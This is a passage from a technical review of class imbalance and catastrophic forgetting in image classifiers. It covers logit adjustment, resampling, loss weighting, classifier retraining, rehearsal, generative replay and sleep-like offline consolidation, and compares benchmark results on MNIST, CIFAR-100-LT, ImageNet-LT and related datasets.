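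By the data processing inequality, an offline phase that uses only the trained weights and random noise cannot increase the information the weights contain about 8s. Replaying the 60 stored 8s can recover details that the first round of training did not capture, but it cannot add information beyond what those 60 images contain. Any further information must come from an outside source, such as new images or a network pretrained on other data.

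Researchers use a linear probe to test whether the hidden layers hold distinctions that the output layer does not use. The probe is a new linear output layer trained on the frozen hidden activity with plenty of labelled images. If the probe recognises 8s and the original network does not, the problem is mostly in the output layer.

### When a class has no examples at all

In sequential training, earlier classes have a count of zero in later stages. The last stage of split MNIST has about 12,000 images, all 8s and 9s. If the network gave every digit a probability of 0.1 on each image, each old digit would have an expected count of 1,200 and a true count of 0, so its logit would be pushed down by a total of 1,200. The logits for 8 and 9 would each be pushed up by 4,800. In practice, the network initially labels many of the new images as older digits, and the old digits it predicts most are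 pushed down hardest.

In the imbalanced example, the downward push on the 8 ends when its expected count has fallen to 60. The push on an old digit never ends, because its slope is the sum of its predicted probabilities, which is always positive. The push only weakens as those probabilities approach zero. The best constant logit for an old digit is therefore the log of zero, or minus infinity.

*DLER* (2026) traces the effect on the output weights. With ReLU units, hidden activity is never negative, so each new image lowers the old class's bias and its weight from every active hidden unit. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* splits the gradient of a new image into a part that passes through the new classes' logits and an interference part that passes through the old classes' logits. Both parts travel back through the hidden layers that the classes share, so those layers change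 too. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a trick that leaves absent classes out of the softmax. This removes the downward push, but the network is then not trained to tell old classes from new ones.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, treat sequential training as the extreme case of minority collapse, because the old classes no longer appear in the loss. They distinguish shallow forgetting, where the network misclassifies old classes but a linear probe on its hidden activity would still classify them correctly, from deep forgetting, where the probe fails too. Their theory assumes that after long training without replay, the network responds to an old class much as it would to a class it has never seen. Under this assumption, new training no longer alters what remains of the old class in the hidden activity, and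 weight decay slowly erases it. At the learning rate and weight decay they used for CIFAR-100 with ordinary replay, their formula shrinks the remainder by a factor of 0.99999 per step, which would halve it in about 69,000 steps. Weight decay also keeps the new classes' activity from growing and obscuring the remainder, so the theory does not imply that switching it off would be better.

Researchers can measure how much of the loss on old classes an offset reverses. In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten stages with a store of 500 old images. With each image they also stored the logits the network gave it at the time, and in later training they kept the network's outputs close to those logits.

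In one variant, they dropped this constraint for classes that the network learned after storing the image, which lowered final accuracy by 14.9 points. Adding a single constant to the logits of the last stage's classes reduced the drop to 1.8 points. In another variant, they kept the stored values but moved them between old classes, so that the score for "wolf" might be assigned to "fox". This lowered accuracy by 4.3 points without the constant and 4.0 with it. Most of the larger drop came from bias towards recent classes. The smaller one came from damage to what the network had learned about how the old classes relate to one another, which adding a constant could not repair.

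### What the theory predicts for real networks

The direction of the bias is easier to predict than its size. Cross-entropy favours common classes over rare ones and present classes over absent ones, whatever the architecture. In one case, Fang and colleagues' simplified model did predict the imbalance ratio at which rare classes' weights merged in a standard network on CIFAR-10, and training then confirmed it. But that result concerns the final state of the output layer after hundreds of epochs, and many experiments on limited data stop much sooner.

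No theorem gives a particular network's accuracy on 8s after training on 60 of them. That accuracy depends on how varied handwritten 8s are, which other digits they resemble and what the hidden layers learn. The exact results instead assume round clouds of points, linear classifiers or freely chosen hidden activity. The offset of 2.3 is also only a first guess. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a trained network's effective prior can differ from the class frequencies, and estimates that prior from the network's own predictions.

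The number of examples per class is also an imperfect predictor of forgetting. Tamajo and colleagues looked for measures that predict which old classes a network forgets most when every class has the same number of stored images. The best predictor was the mismatch, in the last layer, between the gradient from a class's stored images and the gradient from its full original data. The same number of stored images may represent some classes better than others.

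None of these results apply to a noise-driven phase such as SRC, because it has no loss and therefore no gradient to analyse. The theory can be used to identify networks in which such a phase has something to recover, but it gives no reason to expect that a local, noise-driven rule would raise the logits of the right classes.

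## Experiments: restoring rare classes without replay

Several easy remedies for rare classes involve no sleep phase. The simplest needs only the class counts and takes one line of code after training. An offline phase that recovers the 8s is therefore worth having only if it beats these remedies or works where they can't, for instance when the class counts are unknown.

### Resampling and loss weighting

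Oversampling shows the network images of rare classes more often. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, write the common schemes as one formula:

probability of drawing class j = n(j)^q ÷ Σ n(i)^q,

where n(j) is the number of training images of class j and the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary training has q = 1. With q = 0 every class is equally likely, and q = ½ is a compromise known as square-root sampling. Take the training set with 60 images of the digit 8 and 600 of every other digit. With q = 0, the network sees each 8 ten times as often as any other image. A progressive version starts with ordinary sampling and moves a little closer to equal sampling every epoch. Undersampling balances the classes by discarding images instead, which here would leave 600 of the 5,460.

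Loss weighting keeps ordinary sampling but divides each image's loss by how often its class appears in the training data, so a mistake on an 8 counts ten times as much as a mistake on a 3. On average, this changes the network's weights in the same direction as equal sampling. Buda and colleagues treated the two methods as equivalent and tested only oversampling.

Their study is still the largest controlled comparison of the basic remedies. They removed images from chosen classes in balanced datasets to make those classes rare by a known ratio, then tested on balanced images. On MNIST, they trained 22,500 networks with 5,000 images of each common digit and between one and nine rare digits. At the highest ratio, 5,000, each rare digit had a single image. They trained another 640 networks on CIFAR-10, with ratios from 2 to 50, and 15 on ImageNet.

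Oversampling gave the highest AUC in almost every MNIST and CIFAR-10 setting, and undersampling often did worse than no correction. Imbalance did much more harm on the harder task, as it took about 100 times more imbalance on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 to cause a similar drop in performance. To check whether the networks were simply short of images, Buda and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one with five common and five rare classes and one whose class sizes fell in even steps. Networks trained on the first set did much worse, so the distribution of the images matters as well as their number.

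They also tested two-phase training, which trains the whole network on balanced data and then fine-tunes the output layer on the original imbalanced data. Its scores mostly fell between those of resampling and no correction, which is unsurprising because the second step reintroduces the bias toward common classes. The method that later succeeded trains the whole network on the imbalanced data first, then retrains the output layer on balanced data.

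On ImageNet, with 900 of the 1,000 classes cut to 10 images each, oversampling lowered the average AUC from 90.4 with no correction to 88.3. Buda and colleagues warned that differences of one or two points could be chance, but newer results suggest that the drop was real.

### Long-tailed benchmarks

Most recent work uses long-tailed datasets, which have a few very common classes and many rare ones. The sizes below are from *CUE* (2026) and, for CIFAR-100-LT, from Yuan's *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026).

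| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 100 | 10,847 | 500 | 5 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,800 | 1,280 | 5 |
| Places-LT (scenes) | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 | 5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 8,142 | 437,500 | 1,000 | 2 |

Researchers made the first three by discarding images from larger datasets, while iNaturalist is uneven because people photograph some species more than others. The test sets are balanced. Researchers usually divide the classes into common (more than 100 training images), medium (20 to 100) and rare (fewer than 20).

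Yuan compared four sampling methods on CIFAR-100-LT, with three seeds each. Within a seed, every method started from the same weights and the same images.

| Sampling | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 38.4% | 10.8% | 39.7% |
| Square-root | 63.8% | 36.5% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Equal | 57.7% | 32.1% | 9.2% | 34.0% |
| Progressive | 64.9% | 38.6% | 13.5% | 40.0% |

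Equal sampling lowered accuracy in every group, including the rare classes it is meant to help. A class with five images gets about 108 draws per epoch, so the network trains on each image about 22 times per epoch and more than 4,000 times over the 200 epochs. Yuan attributes the lower accuracy to the network memorising these images. Progressive sampling improved accuracy on the rare classes with all three seeds, but only by 2.7 points on average. Yuan reports each run's best test accuracy over all epochs, which slightly inflates every accuracy figure.

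Buda and colleagues concluded that oversampling does not make convolutional networks overfit. The two results are compatible, because the rare classes in their CIFAR-10 experiments never had fewer than 100 images. Their ImageNet classes had as few as 10, and oversampling failed there too. It helped on MNIST even when the rarest digit had a single image, perhaps because handwritten digits vary much less than photographs.

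### Why loss weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They reduced the weight of one class in the loss by factors of up to 256. Early in training, this strongly changed how often the network classified images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the weights and how often it did so.

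They then made one class rare by discarding images and weighted the loss to compensate, but the network still predicted the common class too often.

The effect of class weights probably fades because a large network eventually classifies every training image correctly. It can then lower the loss on all of them at once by scaling up its logits, so it no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on another. Earlier theory had shown that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the decision boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side, a position that depends on where the points are and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect for deep networks. The effect of oversampling should fade in the same way, since repeating an image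 does not change its position.

Weight decay restored part of the effect because it stops the logits from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activity within each batch, also restored part of it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found these partial remedies unsatisfactory because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to class frequencies.

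This probably explains why oversampling worked for Buda and colleagues. All their networks used weight decay, and the MNIST ones trained for only 10,000 steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the weighting experiments, including some on CIFAR-10 with some images removed, and again found that the effect appears early and then fades. A rare-class gain measured after a few epochs of weighted training may therefore not last.

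### Corrections after training

Two remedies work on a network that has already finished training, which makes them the natural rivals of a sleep phase.

The first is logit adjustment, the subtraction of the log prior that the theory of class imbalance recommends. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, predict the class with the largest value of

z(k) − τ log π(k),

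where z(k) is the logit of class k, π(k) is its prior and τ is usually 1. Suppose a smudged digit has a logit of 4.0 for 3 and 2.5 for 8. The log priors are −2.21 and −4.51, so the adjusted values are 6.21 and 7.01, and the answer changes from 3 to 8. The weights stay as they were. Other values of τ can help because networks are often too confident, which puts their logits on the wrong scale.

Menon and colleagues also built the correction into training, with the loss

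−log [exp(z(y) + τ log π(y)) ÷ Σ exp(z(j) + τ log π(j))],

where y is the true class. During training the 8 carries a handicap, so the network has to learn a higher logit for it. At test time the handicap comes off. With τ = 1 this is the same loss as Balanced Softmax, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* notes. Anyone who trains with it should not also subtract the log prior afterwards, because that would correct twice.

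Both versions helped on every dataset Menon and colleagues tried. These are balanced accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | No correction | Shift after training | Correction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 72.8% | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 38.4% | 41.8% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-LT | 46.9% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 61.3% | 66.0% | 66.4% |

With the best value of τ, the shift after training reached 80.9% on CIFAR-10-LT. That is an upper limit, since in practice one has to choose τ without seeing the test results.

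The second remedy is classifier retraining. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs with ordinary sampling. They then froze the hidden layers, reset the output layer to random weights and trained it for 10 epochs with equal sampling. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same images.

| Training | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
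| Ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Equal sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Progressive sampling | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary, then output layer retrained | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, then whole network retrained | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Accuracy more than tripled on the rare classes and fell 4.4 points on the common ones. Retraining the whole network on balanced batches was worse for every group than retraining the output layer alone. Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance may do little harm to the hidden layers and that most of the correctable bias is in the output layer. But accuracy on the rare classes was still 34 points lower than on the common ones. Part of that gap probably comes from missing information, which no change to the output layer can supply.

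Classifier retraining is offline consolidation in all but name, although the idea did not come from sleep.

Kang and colleagues also tested a variant that takes even less computation and needs no images. After ordinary training, the output weights of common classes tend to be larger than those of rare ones. Dividing each class's weights by a power of their overall size, with the power chosen by validation, gave 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, almost the same as retraining. Menon and colleagues found that this works only with some optimisers. Under Adam, the size of the weights did not rise with class frequency, so normalisation had no such difference to correct.

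### Results in 2026

Networks still learn rare classes poorly under plain training. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, plain training reached 10.8% accuracy on rare classes in Yuan's experiments. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) reports 11.9% on rare classes and 64.6% on common ones.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, compared the main remedies under matched conditions, with three seeds each. Their combined method trained the network with Balanced Softmax, then retrained only the output layer on batches with equal numbers of examples from each class.

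| Dataset | Method | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 65.9% | 36.2% | 9.9% | 37.3% |
| | Classifier retraining | 64.7% | 39.3% | 14.8% | 39.6% |
| | Balanced Softmax | 61.9% | 40.4% | 19.9% | 40.7% |
| | Combined | 57.2% | 41.0% | 25.1% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| | Classifier retraining | 65.2% | 50.5% | 32.5% | 49.4% |
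| | Balanced Softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| | Combined | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |

The ImageNet-LT rows are not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. Each overall accuracy is almost exactly the plain average of the accuracies for its three class groups, which suggests that each group contains a third of the classes. Under the usual cut-offs, only about one ImageNet-LT class in seven is rare, so the "rare" group here probably includes many easier classes.

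On ImageNet-LT, the first correction, Balanced Softmax, raised accuracy on rare classes by 15.8 points and lowered it on common classes by 5.3. The second correction raised rare-class accuracy by another 6.9 points but lowered common-class accuracy by 9.1, and overall accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100-LT, the second correction raised rare-class accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered common-class accuracy by 4.7. The second correction was quick, taking 7 to 9% of the original training time on the large datasets and a few minutes on CIFAR.

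The combined method also seems to correct for class imbalance twice. It draws the classes equally but keeps the log prior in the loss, which in theory gives rare classes an advantage as large as their original disadvantage. On Places-LT it left the rare classes at 28.4% and the common ones at 26.2%, which looks like overcorrection. Terven and colleagues did not compare it with a network whose logits they had only shifted further, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from relearning the output layer.

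In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), correcting for class imbalance twice had a similar result on CIFAR-100-LT. Logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% accuracy on the common classes and 26.1% on the rare ones. Adding equal sampling raised rare-class accuracy to 31.4%, but lowered common-class accuracy to 48.7% and overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%. Any offline phase that raises rare-class accuracy could be making the same trade-off.

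More elaborate methods do better. Terven and colleagues list published results of up to 56.5% overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT and 60.4% on ImageNet-LT, but the methods used different networks, training lengths and image augmentation. A simple correction can still improve strong methods slightly. *Prior2Posterior* applied its estimate of the network's effective prior to networks that other methods had already rebalanced, and gained 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist.

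### Pretrained networks

Much recent work on long-tailed data starts from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions, and adapts a small number of its weights. *SciLT* (2026) found that fine-tuning such models brings large gains on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, especially for rare classes. The gains were marginal on iNaturalist, where the model must tell apart more than 8,000 species.

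*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that the CLIP results do not show progress on long-tailed learning, because CLIP has already seen plenty of examples of the "rare" classes. This is a valid criticism of the benchmark, but it hardly matters to someone who needs a working classifier, and a pretrained network is often the best remedy available. Because the gain comes from outside data, a fair test of an offline phase compares it with another method that starts from the same network and the same images.

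### Artificial and natural scarcity

Discarding images from a balanced dataset lets the experimenter set the exact class ratio, change it while everything else stays the same, and train the same network on the full data to see how well it would have done on the rare class. This gives good evidence about what a given correction does at a given ratio.

Experiments that make a class rare by discarding images are weaker evidence about classes that are rare in the world. When an experimenter discards most of the cat images, the remaining ones are still a random sample, and cats are no more similar to the other classes than before. A rare disease may be harder to tell from similar diseases, and its few images may all come from one hospital. Class counts would then not capture the whole problem, and a log-prior shift would correct only the part due to frequency. For a naturally rare class, there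 is also no full dataset to train a control network on.

iNaturalist is the closest of these benchmarks to natural scarcity, and the simple remedies did work there. Normalising the output weights raised overall accuracy from 65.8% to 69.3% in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, with similar accuracy on common, medium and rare species. So naturally rare classes are not always harder. But the test set was balanced and the pictures came from one platform, so this says little about medical images or faults in machinery.

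### Small balanced samples of MNIST

Many tests of offline consolidation use small samples of MNIST, where the usual full-data accuracy of 98% or more is the wrong comparison. The error rates for several methods in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) correspond to these accuracies.

| Training images | Support vector machine on raw pixels | Convolutional network | Scattering features |
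|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84.6% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| 2,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| 5,000 | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

A support vector machine is a classical method that separates classes by the widest possible gap. Scattering features come from fixed filters that need no training, and they change little when a digit is slightly shifted or bent.

Other work gives similar figures. In *An Artificial Neural Network Architecture Based on Context Transformations in Cortical Minicolumns* (2017), an ordinary convolutional network trained on the first 1,000 MNIST images reached 95.3%, or 96.2% with altered copies of the images added. Unlabelled images help further. The network in *Convolutional Clustering for Unsupervised Learning* (2015) learned its filters from the whole training set without labels, then reached 97.5% with 1,000 labelled images and 98.6% with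 3,000.

The convolutional network trained on 300 images made 718 errors on the 10,000 test images. Each digit has roughly 900 or more test images, so the network must have recognized some images of every digit. A 3% sample of MNIST has 1,800 images, six times as many as that network had. If a network trained on a balanced sample of that size never predicts some digits, too few training steps or a biased starting point are likelier causes than scarcity alone.

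## Experiments: replaying stored or generated examples

In the later stages of sequential training, the old classes have no images to resample or reweight. Rehearsal supplies stored or generated images, which restores performance on old classes well but helps much less with classes that never had many images.

### Rehearsal step by step

In split MNIST, a network might learn the digits 0 to 7 and then have to learn 8 and 9. At the end of each stage, the training program stores some images in a fixed-size memory. According to Tamajo and colleagues, a common rule is to keep the same number from each class, chosen at random. A popular alternative, herding, keeps the images whose hidden activity is closest to the class average. Choosing at random works about as well as herding, and more elaborate rules require more computation for modest gains.

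If the data are imbalanced, the program has to enforce equal shares of memory for each class. Reservoir sampling, a standard rule when each image arrives only once, gives every image the same chance of being stored, so the memory ends up with the same imbalance as the data. Dai and colleagues tested this rule on a version of CIFAR-100 with ten times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The number of stored images per class varied by a factor of 15.4. A rule that discards images from the largest class first cut this factor to 1.02 and raised final accuracy from 9.4% to 11.3%.

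In the next stage, the network minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = α × (average loss on the memory) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the new data),

where α is usually ½. With batches of 128 images, the program then draws 64 from the memory and 64 from the new data, and backpropagation treats them all alike. After the stage, the program discards some old images to make room for the new classes, so each class's share of the memory shrinks as classes accumulate.

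Storing hidden activity in place of images takes less space but requires freezing the layers below. *Towards Experience Replay for Class-Incremental Learning in Fully-Binary Networks* (Basso-Bert, Molnos and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in networks whose weights and activations each take one bit. Storing hidden activity gave higher final accuracy when the memory was smaller than 25 megabits, but storing raw images did better with more memory.

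### Why a small memory recreates the imbalance

Suppose the memory holds 800 images, 100 of each old digit. The new stage has about 6,000 images each of 8 and 9. The table compares three ways of mixing the old and new images.

| Mixing rule | Weight of each old digit | Weight of each new digit | New to old | Uses of each stored image per pass through the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all images and shuffle | 0.8% | 46.9% | 60 to 1 | 1 |
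| α = ½ | 6.25% | 25% | 4 to 1 | 15 |
| α = 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 1 to 1 | 60 |

Pooling the images lowers each old digit's logit by log 60, or about 4.1, relative to the new digits. Basso-Bert and colleagues pool the images and then correct the loss for the imbalance. The correction raised final accuracy considerably, although the network learned the new classes slightly less well.

The usual α of ½ still leaves a 4 to 1 imbalance between each new class and each old one, and the imbalance grows as old classes accumulate. Setting α to 0.8, as van de Ven and Tolias did in their fifth stage, removes it, but the network then uses each stored image 60 times for every use of a new one. Oversampling also balances classes by repeating a few images, and on long-tailed data it led networks to memorise the images of the rarest classes.

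### The temporary drop in accuracy

When a new class arrives, accuracy on the old classes often falls sharply and then recovers as training continues. De Lange and colleagues named this the stability gap. Wei, Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues proposed in *Reducing the stability gap for continual learning at the edge* that the imbalance between new data and memory causes the gap.

The experiments used Core50, a dataset of 50 household objects, in 391 stages. The first stage had 3,000 images of ten objects, and each later one had 300 images of a single object. The memory held 500, 1,000 or 1,500 examples. Once all 50 objects have an equal share of the memory, each has 10, 20 or 30 examples, so images of the new object outnumber those of each old one by 30, 15 or 10 to 1.

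Wei and colleagues tried two corrections, loss weighting and undersampling, which cuts the new class to the size of the smallest class in memory. The table gives averages over five runs. The lowest accuracy is each class's worst accuracy at any point after the network first saw it, averaged over classes.

| Memory | Measure | No correction | Loss weights | Fewer new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
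| 500 | Final accuracy | 64.7% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| | Lowest accuracy | 3.2% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | Final accuracy | 74.5% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| | Lowest accuracy | 5.0% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| 1,500 | Final accuracy | 78.0% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| | Lowest accuracy | 6.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

Balancing raised final accuracy by nearly 10 points where the imbalance was worst and made no difference where it was mildest, as expected from the explanation. A network trained on all the data at once reached 84.9%, so with the smallest memory, balancing closed about half the gap to that network.

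Even with a correction, accuracy on the average class fell to about 10% at some point, which the final figures don't show. A test of an offline phase could easily take its "before" measurement during this temporary drop, and the phase would then seem to restore classes that a little more ordinary training would have brought back anyway.

### Generated examples

Around 2020, generated examples seemed the most promising way to rehearse without storing data. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) trained a classifier alongside a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and can then generate images from random codes. In each stage, both networks train on new images and generated ones, and the previous stage's classifier labels the generated images. In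 the main experiment, each batch had 128 new images and 128 generated ones.

On split MNIST, with all ten digits as possible answers, elastic weight consolidation and a similar penalty method failed, while generative replay learned every digit. Even with one generated image for every 128 new ones, generative replay beat all the methods without replay. Cutting the autoencoder's hidden layers to 10 units produced visibly poor digits but lowered accuracy only moderately. Accuracy also improved when the network replayed the new images themselves with the old classifier's outputs as targets, using 2s and 3s in place of 0s and 1s.

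In a control experiment, van de Ven and colleagues reset the classifier to random weights before each stage, after the generator had produced its images, so the classifier had to relearn the old digits from replay alone. Replaying a few images, or poor ones, was then no longer enough. Sparse replay can preserve a class that the network already recognises, but it is a poor way to teach one it doesn't. This matters for rare classes because the network still has to learn a class that was rare from the start.

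Generative replay also scaled badly. When a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten stages, the standard version failed even if the network was given the stage each test image came from. Penalty methods prevented almost all forgetting in that setting. On 100 tasks made by scrambling the pixels of MNIST, the accuracy of generative replay fell quickly after about 15 tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore developed a variant that replays hidden-layer activity, which the classifier generates through its own feedback connections. At the time, it achieved state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-100 among methods that store no data.

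Barry and Love (2022), in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation*, trained a network on generated examples in a separate offline phase. The network had already learned 1,000 categories of photographs, and they taught it 10 new ones with 1,170 training images each. Each epoch stood for a day, and between epochs they ran a "night" of replay. For each category, they recorded the activity its images caused in one layer, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to it, and drew new activity patterns from that distribution. Training on these patterns improved recognition of new photographs. It helped most early in learning and when the patterns came from a late layer.

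Barry and Love also added a controller that learned by trial and error which categories to replay, based on how much each one contributed to the network's performance. They suggest this may explain why sleep seems to favour weak memories in people. All ten categories in their experiments had the same number of images, so the results don't show whether the method helps rare classes, though the idea is appealing.

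### Rehearsal as a sleep phase

Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *SIESTA*, moved rehearsal out of ordinary training altogether. Their network alternates between two phases.

- **Wake.** Each image passes through the first 8 layers, which stay frozen. The program compresses the resulting activity and stores it with its label. Only the output layer changes, and it does so without backpropagation: the weights for a class become a running average of the activity its images cause in the layer before.
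- **Sleep.** The program draws stored activity from the memory and trains the other 11 layers on it with backpropagation. These layers hold 98% of the network's weights.

In the main experiment, the network slept after every 120,000 images of ImageNet, or 100 classes, and each sleep processed 1.28 million stored examples. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.25 points per sleep. When the network slept after every 50 classes, with sleeps of the same length, accuracy was lower even though it trained more in total. Harun and colleagues suggest that frequent sleep disturbs the weights more and so gradually erodes old memories.

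After learning all 1,000 classes, the network trained with sleep had the correct answer among its top five for 83.59% of test images. The same kind of network trained on all the data at once scored 83.31%. When both networks also trained on altered copies of the data, the one trained with sleep scored lower, at 87.00% against 90.74%.

These results are weaker evidence of recovery than they appear. The memory could hold a compressed version of every training image, so the network never had to rely on a small sample of past images. When the memory was limited to 130,000 images, about a tenth of the total, the score fell to 70.14%. The upper layers also trained on the newest classes only during sleep, so the 4.25-point gain combines initial learning of those classes with recovery of older ones.

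During sleep, the method draws the same number of examples from every class. Harun and colleagues chose this rule after comparing eight rules, including ones that favour examples with a high loss, examples close to the class average, or examples the network has rehearsed least. Most rules did about equally well on 300 ImageNet classes of equal size, but only those that drew equally from each class did well on the long-tailed Places-LT dataset.

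In the Places-LT experiment, the network started with 65 randomly chosen classes and learned the other 300 in six steps, with a short sleep after each. The test set had 20 images per class. The figures for the methods that learn in steps are averages over five class orders.

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal with every new image, no sleep | 17.0% |
| Sleep, drawing uniformly from all stored examples | 20.2% |
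| Sleep, drawing equally from each class | 24.9% |
| Ordinary training on all the data at once | 22.5% |

Equal drawing added 4.7 points, and the resulting network outperformed ordinary training on all the data. But Harun and colleagues did not correct for imbalance when training the ordinary network, and the comparison between the two sleep rules suggests that it did worse because of equal drawing, not sleep. They also don't report accuracy separately for common and rare classes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rarest classes.

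Equal sampling lowered accuracy in Yuan's experiments on CIFAR-100-LT. It probably worked for Harun and colleagues because their sleeps were short. Each of the six sleeps processed 38,400 examples, so a class that was present from the start was drawn about 1,100 times in total. If that class had only five images, the network saw each of them about 220 times during sleep, compared with more than 4,000 times in Yuan's training. Harun and colleagues' network also began with layers pretrained on other photographs, while Yuan's learned everything from the long-tailed data.

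In 2023, Harun and Kanan, two of SIESTA's developers, went on to study the temporary drop in accuracy. According to Wei and colleagues, Harun and Kanan traced the drop to the large loss that a new class causes at the output layer and to weights that change too freely. The pair's remedies include using a new class's data to set its initial output weights and letting fewer weights change.

### Unequal forgetting under equal rehearsal

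Tamajo and colleagues measured how unevenly a network forgets classes that have equal shares of memory, using CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They varied the class order, the number of classes per stage and the share of images stored per class (8%, 20% or 40%), then sampled 1,200 training stages from the combinations, with α set to ½.

On a scale where 0 means no forgetting and 1 means complete forgetting, the most and least forgotten classes differed by 0.55 to 0.71 on average. The more forgotten half of the classes differed from the less forgotten half by 0.25 to 0.28, so a few extreme classes do not explain the uneven forgetting. In 12% of stages, the least forgotten class ended with higher accuracy than when the network first learned it, while another class had lost much of its accuracy.

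To find out why, they measured how strongly different parts of a training step work against each old class. Let g be the gradient of a class's loss on all of its original images, the direction that training would follow if nobody had thrown any images away. For any other contribution v to the training step,

interference = −(v · g) ÷ |g|.

This is positive when v pushes the weights in a direction that harms the class. Tamajo and colleagues computed it in the last layer at regular points during each stage and added up the results for three sources:

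- the mismatch between the gradient from the class's stored images and g;
- the same mismatch for all the other old classes;
- the gradient from the new classes, counting only the output weights of the old class in question.

They then ranked the classes by each measure and computed the rank correlation between that ranking and the actual order of forgetting, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

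| Source of interference | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Class's own stored images | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Other classes' stored images | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| New classes | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| All three together | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

An older explanation is that a network forgets the classes that most resemble the new ones. A measure of that resemblance, taken before each stage, had a correlation of only 0.25 with forgetting on the third stage of Tiny-ImageNet.

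One experiment comes closer to showing causes than correlations alone do. Tamajo and colleagues repeated the same stage several times with the same stored images, starting weights and random seed, and changed only the new classes. When the new classes interfered more with an old class, the mismatch from that class's own stored images tended to grow, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. So a set of stored images can represent a class well during one stage and badly during another. This makes it hard to fix the problem by giving vulnerable classes more memory, because the program has to choose the images before the new classes arrive.

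### How long a class waits for replay

Even when every class has the same chance of replay, a class can go many steps without being replayed. Dai and colleagues call the number of training steps between two appearances of a class its rehearsal gap. With 200 classes in memory and eight replayed images per step, random class-balanced draws gave an average gap of about 25 steps, but the longest gap in 3,000 steps was 263. During a long gap, training on the other classes keeps lowering the absent class's logit.

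The remedy is to shuffle the classes, replay one image from each, and reshuffle after every class has been replayed. With C classes and b replayed images per step, the gap between replays of the same class is at most 2⌈C/b⌉ − 1 steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 200 classes and eight images per step, the limit is 49 steps. The average gap and the amount of replay stay the same.

When Dai and colleagues trained networks from scratch on imbalanced data, the rarest third of classes gained 1.0 to 1.7 points over random balanced draws, at least as much as the most common third. Overall accuracy stayed low, rising from 11.2% to 12.6% on CIFAR-100 with a 10-to-1 imbalance, because the network saw each new image only once and replayed only eight old ones per step.

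In a control with a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100, the "rare" third of classes lost 2.25 points. Dai and colleagues warn that rare classes can lose accuracy in such settings, but the classes in that third were probably not rare. The average change in the control, −1.09 points, is identical to the one they report for training data with equal class sizes. When the data were imbalanced and each step replayed eight images, the pretrained network gained 1.5 to 3.5 points overall. With 32 images per step, the gaps were already short and the shuffled deck made no clear difference.

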